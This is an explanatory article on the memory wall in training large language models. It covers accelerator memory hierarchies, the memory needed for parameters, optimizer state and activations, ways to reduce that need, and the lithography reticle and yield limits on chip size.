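# The memory wall in large-model training: memory, chip size and the limits to scaling AI accelerators

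## What is the memory wall, and which parts of an accelerator does it involve?

The memory wall is the point at which a computer stops getting faster because its memory cannot deliver data quickly enough, however fast its arithmetic is. Wulf and McKee (1995), computer scientists at the University of Virginia, named the problem in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, where they were writing about ordinary microprocessors. The term is now used mostly in artificial intelligence, and its meaning has widened to include memory capacity and the links between chips.

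Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Developers do this on accelerators, processors that specialise in the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all of this work. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). A current accelerator can perform quadrillions of operations a second, but only if the numbers it needs reach its arithmetic units in time.

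### Where the data sits

An accelerator is sold as a package that joins a processor to its memory. The processor consists of one or more dies, each a single piece of patterned silicon. It has a hundred or more nearly identical cores, each with its own arithmetic units, registers (which hold the numbers in use at that instant) and static random-access memory (SRAM), which is small and very fast. The cores also share a larger pool of on-die SRAM called the L2 cache. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertical stacks of memory dies, sits beside the processor die in the same package.

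The sizes and read times below are for the H100, a GPU two generations older than NVIDIA's current Rubin, as an example. The sizes come from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025), and the read times come from *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (Manjunath and Ramachandra, 2026).

| Level | Location | Capacity | Time for one read |
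|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | in each core | 256 KB per core | – |
| L1 cache and shared memory (SRAM) | in each core | 256 KB per core | 17 ns |
| L2 cache (SRAM) | on the die, common to all cores | 50 MB | 145 ns |
| HBM | in the package, beside the die | 80 GB | 353 ns |

With 132 active cores, the memory on the die totals a little under 120 MB, and HBM holds nearly 700 times as much. A separate study, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), also found that read time rises at each level. On average across three GPUs, L2 latency was about 6.5 times that of L1, and main GPU memory latency was about 2.1 times that of L2.

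HBM is in the accelerator's package but not on the processor die, so the many descriptions that call it "on-chip" are wrong. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as off-chip stacks behind the L2 cache. Every byte that travels from HBM to a core has to cross the edge of a die, which is where much of the trouble lies. NVIDIA's B200 has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*), and NVIDIA counts twelve chips in the newer Rubin GPU, including HBM. Reads also take longer from more distant memory within the package. On the B200, Fan and colleagues measured about 552 clock cycles for a read from the nearer HBM and 920 for a read from the farther part.

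Bandwidth drops sharply outside the package. Some GPUs share an address space with a neighbouring general-purpose processor, so a program can use both memories as if they were one, but their speeds differ greatly. In *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) tested NVIDIA's GB200 and recorded 3,963 GB/s from the GPU's own HBM and 304 GB/s from the processor's memory. When the data exceeded the GPU's memory by a quarter, the system had to keep moving blocks in and out, and throughput fell from more than 4,600 GB/s to between 968 and 1,214 GB/s.

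The remaining places to hold data are the memories of other accelerators. A Rubin GPU reads its own HBM at 19.2 TB/s. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 3 TB/s for the GPU's links to the other 71 GPUs in its rack, and 0.45 TB/s, counting both directions, for its connection to the network outside the rack.

### One training step

A large training run takes many thousands of steps. At the start of each step, HBM holds the parameters and the optimizer state, which consists of the running averages and high-precision copies that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter.

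In the forward pass, the accelerator runs a batch of text through the model one layer at a time. For each layer, it copies a block of parameters and a block of the layer's input from HBM, through the L2 cache, into the cores' SRAM. The arithmetic units multiply the two blocks and add up the products in registers or, from the Blackwell generation on, in a separate 256 KB store in each core. Only the finished sums, called activations, go back to HBM. They feed the next layer, and most of them must then stay in memory for the backward pass.

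The forward pass ends with a prediction for every token (a word or fragment of a word) and a measure of how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter. The gradient is how the error would change with that parameter, and it gives the direction and size of the correction. Computing the gradients requires moving the parameters from HBM to the cores a second time, along with the stored activations. If the developers chose to discard some activations, the cores recompute them instead.

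When many accelerators train one model, each typically processes a different share of the batch and computes different gradients. The accelerators have to combine these gradients over the links before the step can finish. If developers have also split the model itself across accelerators, activations cross the links during both passes.

The weight update comes last. For every parameter, the accelerator reads the old value, the gradient and the optimizer state from HBM, does roughly a dozen operations and writes the new values back. Nearly all of this work is moving data, whereas in the matrix products of the forward and backward passes, each number can be used in hundreds or thousands of operations after being read from HBM once.

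### Capacity, bandwidth and latency

Memory can limit training in three separate ways, through its capacity, its bandwidth or its latency. Suppose a bakery keeps its flour in a store across the yard. The store holds 80 kg (capacity), a conveyor belt delivers 2 kg a minute (bandwidth), and each kilogram arrives ten minutes after the baker orders it (latency).

Capacity is the 80 kg that the store can hold. A batch of dough that needs 140 kg does not fit, and a faster belt would not help. Bandwidth is the 2 kg a minute that the belt can carry, so emptying a full store takes 40 minutes. Latency is the ten minutes between placing an order and receiving it. A baker who waits for each kilogram to arrive before ordering the next gets one kilogram every ten minutes, a twentieth of what the belt can carry. If the baker orders ahead so that 20 kg is always on the way, the belt runs full and the delay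 no longer limits the rate of delivery.

The H100's memory works the same way. It holds 80 GB and has a rated bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, so a full read takes about 24 milliseconds. With a latency of 353 nanoseconds, the GPU must keep about 1.2 MB of requests in flight to use all of that bandwidth, or about 9 KB per core. Manjunath and Ramachandra use the same relation, that achieved bandwidth equals bytes in flight divided by latency, and their GPUs reached 91 to 94% of rated bandwidth in simple streaming reads. A model can also be too big for the memory, like the oversized batch of dough. Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, which needs 140 GB when one H100 holds 80 GB.

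Latency is the least troublesome of the three for training, because the numbers needed to multiply large matrices are known well in advance. This is fortunate because latency has improved much less than bandwidth. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared four technologies over 20 to 25 years and found that bandwidth had improved 120 to 2,200 times, and latency only 4 to 20 times.

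### Arithmetic intensity and the balance point

Whether bandwidth or arithmetic sets the pace depends on the work as well as on the machine. Engineers count work in floating-point operations (FLOP), with a multiplication followed by an addition as two, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The balance point of an accelerator is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, combine the two in one rule:

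attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Below the balance point, the arithmetic units wait for data. Above it, memory keeps up and the arithmetic units are the limit.

Rubin's peak for 16-bit numbers is 4 quadrillion FLOP/s. Dividing this by its memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s gives a balance point of about 208 FLOP per byte. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes 2*n*³ FLOP. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3*n*² numbers, or 6*n*² bytes, so the intensity is *n*/3 FLOP per byte, which passes 208 once *n* reaches about 625. Large models use matrices with thousands of rows, so the intensity of these products is well above the balance point. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte and the GPU runs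 at less than half a percent of its peak. The intensity of the weight update is no higher.

The *n*/3 figure is a best case. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and Memory Wall* that a count of this kind assumes the fast local memory can hold both matrices whole. Real matrices are often too big for SRAM, so the cores have to fetch some blocks from HBM more than once.

Smaller number formats do not remove the problem. With 8-bit numbers, Rubin's peak rises to 17.5 quadrillion FLOP/s and its balance point to about 911 FLOP per byte. Halving the bytes per number doubles the intensity of a given product, but the balance point rises more than fourfold. Dividing peak speed by bandwidth also gives a balance point for the links between accelerators. To keep its arithmetic units busy at 16 bits, Rubin would need to perform about 1,300 FLOP for every byte that crosses its links within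 the rack and almost 9,000 for every byte sent over the network.

### The argument of 1995

Others had complained about memory before Wulf and McKee. John Backus was writing of a "von Neumann bottleneck" between processor and memory in 1977, as Kruger (2008) recalled at the Hot Chips conference, and McKee (2003) credited John Ousterhout with a warning about bandwidth in 1989. What the 1995 note added was a short calculation with a date at the end of it. It starts from the average time a processor needs to reach memory:

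*t*avg = *p* × *t*c + (1 − *p*) × *t*m

Here *p* is the share of accesses that find their data in the cache, *t*c is the access time of the cache, and *t*m that of the main memory (DRAM). Wulf and McKee then gave the cache every advantage. It keeps pace with the processor, so *t*c is always one cycle, and it never drops anything the program will want again, so the only misses are first-time reads. They set these at 1% of accesses and started with DRAM four times slower than the cache. At least a fifth of instructions refer to memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, therefore, memory alone determines how long a program runs, and a faster processor changes nothing. (Gholami and colleagues retell this with 20% as the share of data missing from the cache, which is not what the original says.)

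DRAM was getting 7% faster each year, while Wulf and McKee used an estimate of 80% for processors. At those rates, the average memory access would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

The speed gap grows exponentially because it is the ratio of two exponentials. It multiplies by 1.80/1.07, or 1.68, each year, so it doubles about every 16 months. The starting point therefore has little effect on when the wall arrives. If DRAM had begun 16 times slower than the cache instead of four, the wall would have come less than three years sooner. With a hit rate of 99.8% instead of 99%, it would still have been only 11 or 12 years away.

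Wulf and McKee called their prediction "probably wrong too", because every earlier forecast that computer performance would stop improving had failed. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl of TU Wien argues that the error lies in assuming a fixed miss rate. The number of first-time reads depends on how much memory a program accesses, and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes. A long-running program that keeps reusing the same data will therefore continue to benefit from faster processors, and programmers can rewrite other programs to reuse more data.

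The objection is a good one, and for AI it matters more than the original dates. Arithmetic intensity measures how much a program reuses data, and large matrix products reuse it heavily. The 1995 argument still holds for machines, whose balance point rises as long as arithmetic improves faster than bandwidth. But it does not show that every program must end up waiting for memory, and the large matrix products that make up the heaviest part of training may not.

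### From one processor to many

After manufacturers began putting several cores on a chip, concern grew that the bandwidth the cores share would limit performance, as Shalf (2007) described in *About Memory Bandwidth*. This is a different problem from the slowness of a single memory access. Gholami and colleagues use "memory wall" to cover capacity, bandwidth and latency at every level, from the caches to the links between accelerators. Patel and Singh add energy. In the figures they cite, fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the die takes only a few. Those figures are for an older manufacturing process and ordinary DRAM, so they indicate the rough size of the gap but not how much energy HBM uses today.

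The term is so broad that it is easy to misuse. Someone who says that training has hit the memory wall may mean that the model does not fit in memory, that HBM is too slow, or that the network is too slow, and each problem has a different remedy. Janapa Reddi treats communication and memory as separate limits and says that a limit "binds" when relaxing it would speed up the whole system the most. By this definition, only one limit binds at a time, and when it is removed, another binds.

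As models grow, the first limit they usually reach is the memory of a single accelerator, which can no longer hold the model and its optimizer state. Manufacturers cannot solve this by making ever larger chips, because lithography machines print only a limited area in one exposure. Developers therefore join many chips together, and each chip then needs data from the others, which travels over links far slower than its own HBM. As a training run gets larger, moving that data can eventually take longer than the arithmetic.

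## How much memory does training a large model need?

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB when each parameter is a 16-bit number. Training it takes at least eight times as much memory, even before the accelerators process any text, because every parameter also needs a gradient and optimizer state. Activations need additional memory, in some runs more than everything else combined.

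### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most developers train large models in mixed precision. The accelerator runs the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers for speed, and the weight update with 32-bit numbers for accuracy. Adam, the standard algorithm for the update, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Each step is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients swing widely takes smaller steps.

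Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what this costs:

| Item | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the forward and backward passes | 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradients | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of their squares | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Training fails easily without the master copy because a single update changes a weight very little. In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, the next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small changes until they are large enough to show up in the 16-bit weights.

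One trillion parameters need 16 TB of memory at 16 bytes each. In 2019, that would have filled 500 GPUs of 32 GB each. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so 56 of them can hold the 16 TB if developers divide it among them, but they would have almost no room left for activations.

The usual convention is still 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses it. This is somewhat low in practice, because many developers add up gradients in 32 bits, which takes two more bytes. NVIDIA's report on its Megatron Core training software, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), lists 810 GB of weights, 1,620 GB of gradients and 4,860 GB of optimizer state for Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters, a total of 18 bytes per parameter. Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Intelligence*, count 20, probably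 because they include both a 16-bit gradient and a 32-bit sum.

The software needs working space as well. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that a temporary buffer for combining gradients would take 6 GB. They also saw runs stop for lack of memory even though more than 30% of it was free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use.

### Activations

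The memory needed for activations depends on both the size of the model and how much text the accelerators process at once. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 needs 24 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, and about 60 GB for activations when it processes 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens together.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. They went through one layer and counted everything that the backward pass will need:

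activation bytes per layer = *s* × *b* × *h* × (34 + 5*as*/*h*)

Here *s* is the number of tokens in a sequence, and *b* is the microbatch size, the number of sequences that the accelerators process together. The hidden dimension, *h*, is how many numbers represent each token between layers, and *a* is the number of attention heads. Attention is the step in which each token draws on other tokens, and each head does this separately.

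The 34 bytes consist of 11 for the attention block, 19 for the feed-forward block and 4 for two normalisation steps. The other term comes from the attention scores. Every head computes a score for every pair of tokens, so there are *as*² scores per sequence, and the backward pass needs 5 bytes for each.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers, 96 attention heads and a hidden dimension of 12,288, and OpenAI trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens. For one sequence, *s* × *b* × *h* is about 25.2 million and 5*as*/*h* is 80. The activations therefore take 25.2 million × (34 + 80) bytes, or 2.87 GB, per layer and 275 GB for the whole model. Weights, gradients and optimizer state need 2,800 GB, so processing ten sequences at once would about double the total. A training batch contains far more than ten sequences, but the accelerators can process a few at a time, adding up the gradients and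 reusing the same memory.

Much current software no longer stores the scores. Attention routines such as FlashAttention compute them block by block in SRAM and recompute them in the backward pass. This removes the 5*as*/*h* term, and one sequence through GPT-3 then needs 82 GB.

### Long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

Models that reason at length or work through large collections of documents need training on long sequences. For one sequence of 65,536 tokens, 32 times as many as GPT-3 used, the full formula gives 200 TB in a model of GPT-3's size, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the sequence length. If the scores are not stored, memory grows only in proportion to length and reaches 2.6 TB, which is still almost as much as the weights, gradients and optimizer state take up.

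Published totals can differ tenfold depending on which of these methods they assume. The Megatron Core report gives 5,575 GB of activations for Llama-405B with a sequence of about 8,000 tokens. For that model, the formula gives about 6,000 GB if the scores are stored and 575 GB if they are not, so the published figure appears to include them.

Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than ordinary "dense" models that do the same amount of arithmetic per token. In most of their layers, the feed-forward block consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the 37 billion, but memory has to hold all 685 billion, because the next token may go to any expert and each expert has its own gradients and optimizer state. At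 16 bytes per parameter, this takes 11 TB, compared with 0.6 TB for the equivalent dense model. Newer models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, a ratio of 33 compared with 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

Experts also add activations, because DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts and has to keep the intermediate results from all of them. The Megatron Core report works out the memory per GPU for training this model on 256 GPUs with 16-bit arithmetic. Weights and gradients need 36.4 GB, master weights and optimizer state 32.1 GB, and activations 131 GB. The total of 199.5 GB is two and a half times what an H100 holds. Spreading the experts over more GPUs would reduce the memory for parameters but not for activations. The router also sometimes sends an unusually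 large number of tokens to one expert, so the GPU that holds that expert needs spare memory.

### Ways to reduce the requirement

For the same DeepSeek-V3 configuration, the report estimates what several measures save on each GPU:

| Measure | Saving per GPU | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute selected activations | 42.4 GB | less than 5% more arithmetic |
| Apply the router's weighting earlier in each expert | 26.3 GB | none |
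| Store some activations in 8 bits | 16 GB | lower precision, extra conversion work |
| Move optimizer state and master weights to host memory between updates | 15–20 GB | 0.1–0.2 seconds per step |
| Store Adam's running averages in 16 bits | 10–12 GB | negligible effect on training |

These savings overlap. For example, storing activations in 8 bits saves no memory on those that the GPU discards and recomputes. Even without this overlap, each GPU would still need about 83 GB, slightly more than an H100 has. Developers using H100s therefore have to recompute more, move more data out of the GPU or divide the model further.

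**Recomputation.** In the simplest form, full recomputation, the accelerator keeps only the input of each layer and discards the other activations. During the backward pass, it runs each layer forward again to restore them. For GPT-3 this cuts the activations of one sequence from 275 GB to under 5 GB, but Korthikanti and colleagues found that it made training 30 to 40% slower. They proposed selective recomputation, which recomputes only the attention scores and the values derived directly from them, because these take up a lot of memory but need few operations to compute. For GPT-3 this saves 70% of activation memory while adding 2.7% more operations. When they timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation added 39% to the time and selective recomputation added 7%.

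That advice no longer holds for long sequences. At 64,000 tokens, attention makes up as much as 72% of DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic. According to the Megatron Core report, recomputing it reduces speed by about 16% and saves only 9 GB, while recomputing other parts of the model saves 89.8 GB with a similar or smaller slowdown. Recomputing whole expert layers is also slow, because the GPUs must send the tokens to the experts again. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers extended their software so that they could choose which individual tensors to recompute.

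**8-bit and 4-bit training.** Developers generally keep the gradients, master weights and running averages at higher precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training does not halve the memory. Replacing the 16-bit weights with 8-bit ones lowers the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 15. Conventional software keeps the 16-bit weights too, which raises the total to 17. Most of the memory saving is in activations, and it is limited there too, because only about 32 GB of DeepSeek-V3's 131 GB of activations are inputs to matrix products that the GPU can store in 8 bits. The bigger benefit of small formats is faster arithmetic.

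NVIDIA has taken 4-bit training further than anyone else has publicly reported. In its NVFP4 format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. The company used the format to pretrain a 120-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026) and then a larger model (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). To check the larger model, the developers branched off from the run at three points, switched to 16-bit numbers and trained for another 74 billion tokens each time. The training loss, which measures prediction error, differed from that of the 4-bit run by less than 0.4% on average. This is good evidence that 4-bit training is stable at scale, but it does not show how good the model would have been after a complete 16-bit run, because each branch was short and started from weights that 4-bit training had produced. The format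 also needs some safeguards, so the developers kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers at higher precision and rounded gradients up or down at random to prevent rounding errors from all going in the same direction.

**Leaner optimizers.** Adam's two running averages take up half of the 16 bytes per parameter. Storing each average in 16 bits saves four bytes, and the update itself can still use 32-bit arithmetic. An optimizer that keeps only one average, such as Muon, also saves four bytes. Muon, which DeepSeek used for V4, averages the gradients of a whole weight matrix and then rescales the result so that no direction dominates the update. DeepSeek said it adopted Muon for faster learning and greater stability, so the memory saving was an added benefit.

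A later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), avoids Adam for its large lookup tables, called Engram, because Adam would have needed a great deal of optimizer state for them. It uses a method that keeps a single average instead, which also gave better results. It still uses a version of Adam for normalisation weights and other small items, where the saving would be trivial. The main drawback of these methods is complexity. Muon, for example, needs whole matrices for its update, so it is harder to use when the optimizer state is divided among accelerators.

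**Offloading.** A GPU's host processor has its own memory, which is larger and cheaper than HBM. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes two early systems for using it: ZeRO-Offload, which moves data and some computation to the host, and ZeRO-Infinity, which adds solid-state drives. The problem is the slow link between GPU and host. In earlier work that Rajbhandari and colleagues cite, transfers over this link took up to half of the training time.

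Faster links and better scheduling have greatly reduced how much offloading slows training. The GPU needs optimizer state only for the weight update, so the software can move that state to host memory during the forward and backward passes. It can also move one layer's activations there while the GPU computes the next layer. In NVIDIA's tests, offloading activations cut DeepSeek-V3's memory use from 169 GB to 151 GB per GPU and slowed training by 1.6%.

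### Model size and accelerator memory since 2018

Gholami and colleagues found that every two years from 2018 to 2022, the parameter counts of leading transformer models grew 410-fold while the memory of a single accelerator only doubled. This finding is often cited as evidence for the memory wall, but that rate of model growth did not last. If it had, the 530 billion parameters of MT-NLG, one of the largest models of early 2022, would have become about 90 quadrillion by early 2026.

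DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about three times as many parameters as MT-NLG. Over the same four years, memory per accelerator rose 3.6 times, from 80 GB to 288 GB, close to its old pace of doubling every two years. At 16 bytes per parameter, MT-NLG would have filled the memory of 106 accelerators of its day, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill that of 89 Rubins. By this measure, model size is no longer outgrowing memory per accelerator. However, the comparison excludes the leading closed laboratories, which do not publish their models' sizes. An unofficial 2023 estimate put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters.

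The kind of model has also changed, which parameter counts don't show. MT-NLG is dense and uses all of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses less than a tenth as many. Training now keeps far more bytes in memory for each operation, and longer sequences increase the memory needed for activations. Memory pressure has therefore eased less than parameter counts suggest.

### What would more memory per accelerator achieve?

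Adding memory to each accelerator reduces the number needed to hold a model. Tithi and colleagues, at Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, found in simulations that it would also make training faster, even when the model already fits. They modelled 512 GPUs training a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, based on estimates for GPT-4, on sequences of 32,768 tokens. They varied each GPU's HBM from 80 GB to 1,280 GB, and included an unlimited case, while keeping arithmetic speed and bandwidth constant. For each memory size, the program searched for the fastest way to divide the work. The simulator's predictions were within 10% of results from 64 real H100s.

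Throughput rose 4.9-fold from the smallest memory to the largest, mainly because the GPUs spent less time communicating. With 80 GB per GPU, the program had to split individual layers across 16 GPUs, which constantly exchanged partial results. Communication from splitting layers and experts took 79% of the run time, compared with 1.6% with 640 GB per GPU. More memory also lets the GPUs keep activations they would otherwise recompute, and makes offloading unnecessary.

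The 4.9-fold gain is relative to a baseline whose memory was almost full before it held any activations. By the team's count of 20 bytes per parameter, the model needs 36 TB, and the baseline's 512 GPUs with 80 GB each have 41 TB in total. The baseline GPU was also an unlikely design, with the memory capacity of an H100 but more than four times its arithmetic speed. Most of the gain came by 320 GB per GPU, close to what accelerators now have. The gain was smaller, at 3.75 times, on a hypothetical optical network with equal bandwidth between all GPUs, because splitting the model adds less overhead there.

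In the simulation, a model with 29 trillion parameters needed at least 320 GB per GPU to train, and throughput rose slowly as memory increased to 1,280 GB. On the optical network, throughput at 1,280 GB was only 1.2 times that at 320 GB. The team recommends about 1.3 TB per GPU, which is reasonable for a model of that size but far more than the smaller model could use.

NVIDIA has measured the same effect on real hardware, on a smaller scale. Its engineers offloaded activations while training Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and used the freed memory to stop splitting individual layers across pairs of GPUs. Training ran 15% faster, and memory use per GPU stayed almost the same, at 175 GB compared with 172 GB.

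## Why can a single chip not be made larger?

The machines that print chips limit the size of a processor die because they cover only 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square mm, in one exposure. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after the reticle, or mask, which is the plate that carries the pattern. Leading accelerator dies have been close to this size since 2020. Without this limit, a larger die would be the simplest way to give an accelerator more memory, because it would have room for more SRAM and a longer edge for HBM.

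### How a scanner prints a die

A chip has dozens of patterned layers. For each layer, the factory coats a silicon wafer 300 mm across with a light-sensitive film, and a machine called a scanner projects a mask's pattern onto the film. According to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, a typical 5 nm design uses about a dozen masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest layers, and a few dozen more for deep ultraviolet light.

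The patterned part of a standard mask measures 104 by 132 mm. The scanner's optics shrink the image fourfold in both directions, to a field of 26 by 33 mm on the wafer. During the exposure, the mask and the wafer move so that a narrow slit of light, as wide as the field, sweeps along its 33 mm length. The scanner then steps to the next field. A wider field would need larger optics of the same precision, and a longer one would need a larger mask.

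ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV scanners. Its page for the *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, an EUV scanner for 5 nm and 3 nm chips, gives a maximum field of 26 by 33 mm. ASML lists the same field for one of its deep ultraviolet machines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* gives the field as 26 mm square, or 676 square mm, which cannot be right because NVIDIA sells larger dies.

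NVIDIA's A100 die, from 2020, measures 826 square mm and its H100 die 814, according to a magazine article on Readly (2024). These are 96% and 95% of the reticle limit. With little room left to grow, NVIDIA put two dies in each Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA also describes the two dies in Rubin as "reticle limited", and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each at about 800 square mm.

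### Why the newest scanners print a smaller field

ASML's latest EUV scanners print finer features but cover only half the area in each exposure. To print finer features with the same light, a scanner has to focus a wider cone of light onto the wafer. The numerical aperture (NA) measures the width of this cone. It is 0.33 in ordinary EUV scanners and 0.55 in the new "High-NA" ones, which can print features of 8 nm instead of 13 nm.

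The difficulty is at the mask. EUV masks are mirrors, so light has to arrive at an angle and leave along a separate path. The cone at the mask depends on how much the optics shrink the image:

NA at the mask = NA at the wafer ÷ reduction factor

With fourfold reduction, the numerical aperture (NA) at the mask would rise from 0.083 to 0.138. The incoming and outgoing cones of light would then overlap, and the mask's coating would reflect the steepest rays poorly, reducing contrast. *EUV High-NA scanner to extend EUV single exposure* (van Schoot, van Setten and colleagues, 2016) showed that a larger reduction would restore the contrast and was needed in only one direction. High-NA optics therefore shrink the image eightfold along the scan and fourfold across it. A mask of the same size now prints a field of 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square mm, which is half the original field. Eightfold reduction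 in both directions would have left only a quarter.

Covering a wafer takes twice as many of these half fields, which slows production. To limit the slowdown, ASML's design doubles the wafer's acceleration between exposures and quadruples the mask's.

This does not mean that accelerator dies will soon shrink by half, because chipmakers use High-NA only for the most demanding layers and can often print those with several ordinary EUV exposures instead. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) reports IBM's finding that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one, so it saves money only if it replaces at least three. TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs, plans to start using High-NA in volume production in 2030. Designers who want both a full-size die and High-NA layers will then need either stitching or larger masks.

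Stitching prints one layer of the die as two neighbouring exposures from two masks, and every line that crosses the seam must line up across it. An engineer at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that a 2 nm misalignment between the masks would change the size of features at the seam by at least 10%. Designers can keep critical circuits away from the seam, or route wires over it through another layer. In one study, leaving the seam area empty reduced the top speed of a single-core design by up to 3% and raised its power use by up to 3%. A Synopsys team reduced the penalty to less than 0.5% in area and about 0.2% in performance by rearranging the circuits so that fewer lines crossed the seam.

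The lost scanner time costs more than these design changes. Lithography consultant Harry Levinson estimates that halving the field could cut a scanner's output by up to 40%. Intel, the first to install High-NA machines, says a double-length mask would raise output by 23 to 50%, which implies that the half field reduces output by 19 to 33%.

Intel also measured an alignment error of only 0.6 nm between its High-NA and ordinary EUV scanners, and together with ASML declared that stitching carries no penalty. Patel and Koch doubted that chip design companies would be easily persuaded. Intel now offers its customers stitching and the design software for it. According to ASML (2026), Intel has processed more than a million wafers with High-NA, including test and research wafers, and uses it for some layers of certain Panther Lake processors. These are laptop chips with small dies, so they provide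 little evidence of how well stitching would work on an 800 square mm die.

Doubling the length of the mask from 6 to 12 inches would bring the High-NA field back to 26 by 33 mm, remove the seam and make the scanners more productive. But 6-inch masks have been standard since the 1980s, and Levinson counts 14 types of equipment that would have to change. Some mask-making tools would cost twice as much. The blank plates are a particular problem because larger ones are harder to keep free of defects and internal stress.

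ASML's chief executive called larger masks "a no-brainer" in 2024 (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*), but there was no firm timetable until September 2026, when ASML and TSMC set a target of 2031 for a pilot line and 2033 for production readiness (ASML, 2026). Intel and Samsung also support the change, but only TSMC's announcement included dates (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). If all goes to plan, High-NA scanners will regain the present limit of 858 square mm in 2033, but none of these plans would raise that limit.

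### Defects and yield

Even if a scanner could print a larger field, larger dies would be more likely to contain a defect. A speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern can ruin a circuit. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies with none is

yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. Foundries rarely publish *D*. The table assumes 0.1 defects per square cm, which is also the value that SemiAnalysis uses in its example.

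| Die | Area (mm²) | Average defects per die | Dies without a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small die | 100 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Half field | 429 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Full field | 858 | 0.86 | 42% |
| Two fields stitched into one die | 1,716 | 1.72 | 18% |

A manufacturer can save silicon by testing smaller dies before joining them, because it discards only the faulty ones. To get 858 square mm of flawless silicon, it would need to process about 2,020 square mm of full-field dies but only 1,320 square mm of half-field dies.

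Smaller dies are not always cheaper, however. SemiAnalysis compared one die of 25 by 32 mm with a pair of 13.5 by 32 mm dies. It put the silicon cost at $567 for the single die and $541 for the pair, a saving that packaging would probably use up. The pair would have cost $430, but two dies of that width do not fit side by side in the scanner's 26 mm field, so the scanner has to make almost twice as many exposures per wafer. SemiAnalysis chose the dimensions to show the worst case, and a die with a better shape would waste much less of the field.

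Accelerators also tolerate many defects, because they consist largely of identical cores. The H100's full die has 144 cores, according to NVIDIA's description of the design, but the product uses only 132. NVIDIA can therefore switch off up to 12 faulty cores and still sell the GPU. At 0.1 defects per square cm, only 44% of H100 dies would be free of defects. If the cores take up half of the die and a defect in a core disables only that core, then only defects in the other half would make a die unusable, and 67% of the dies could be used.

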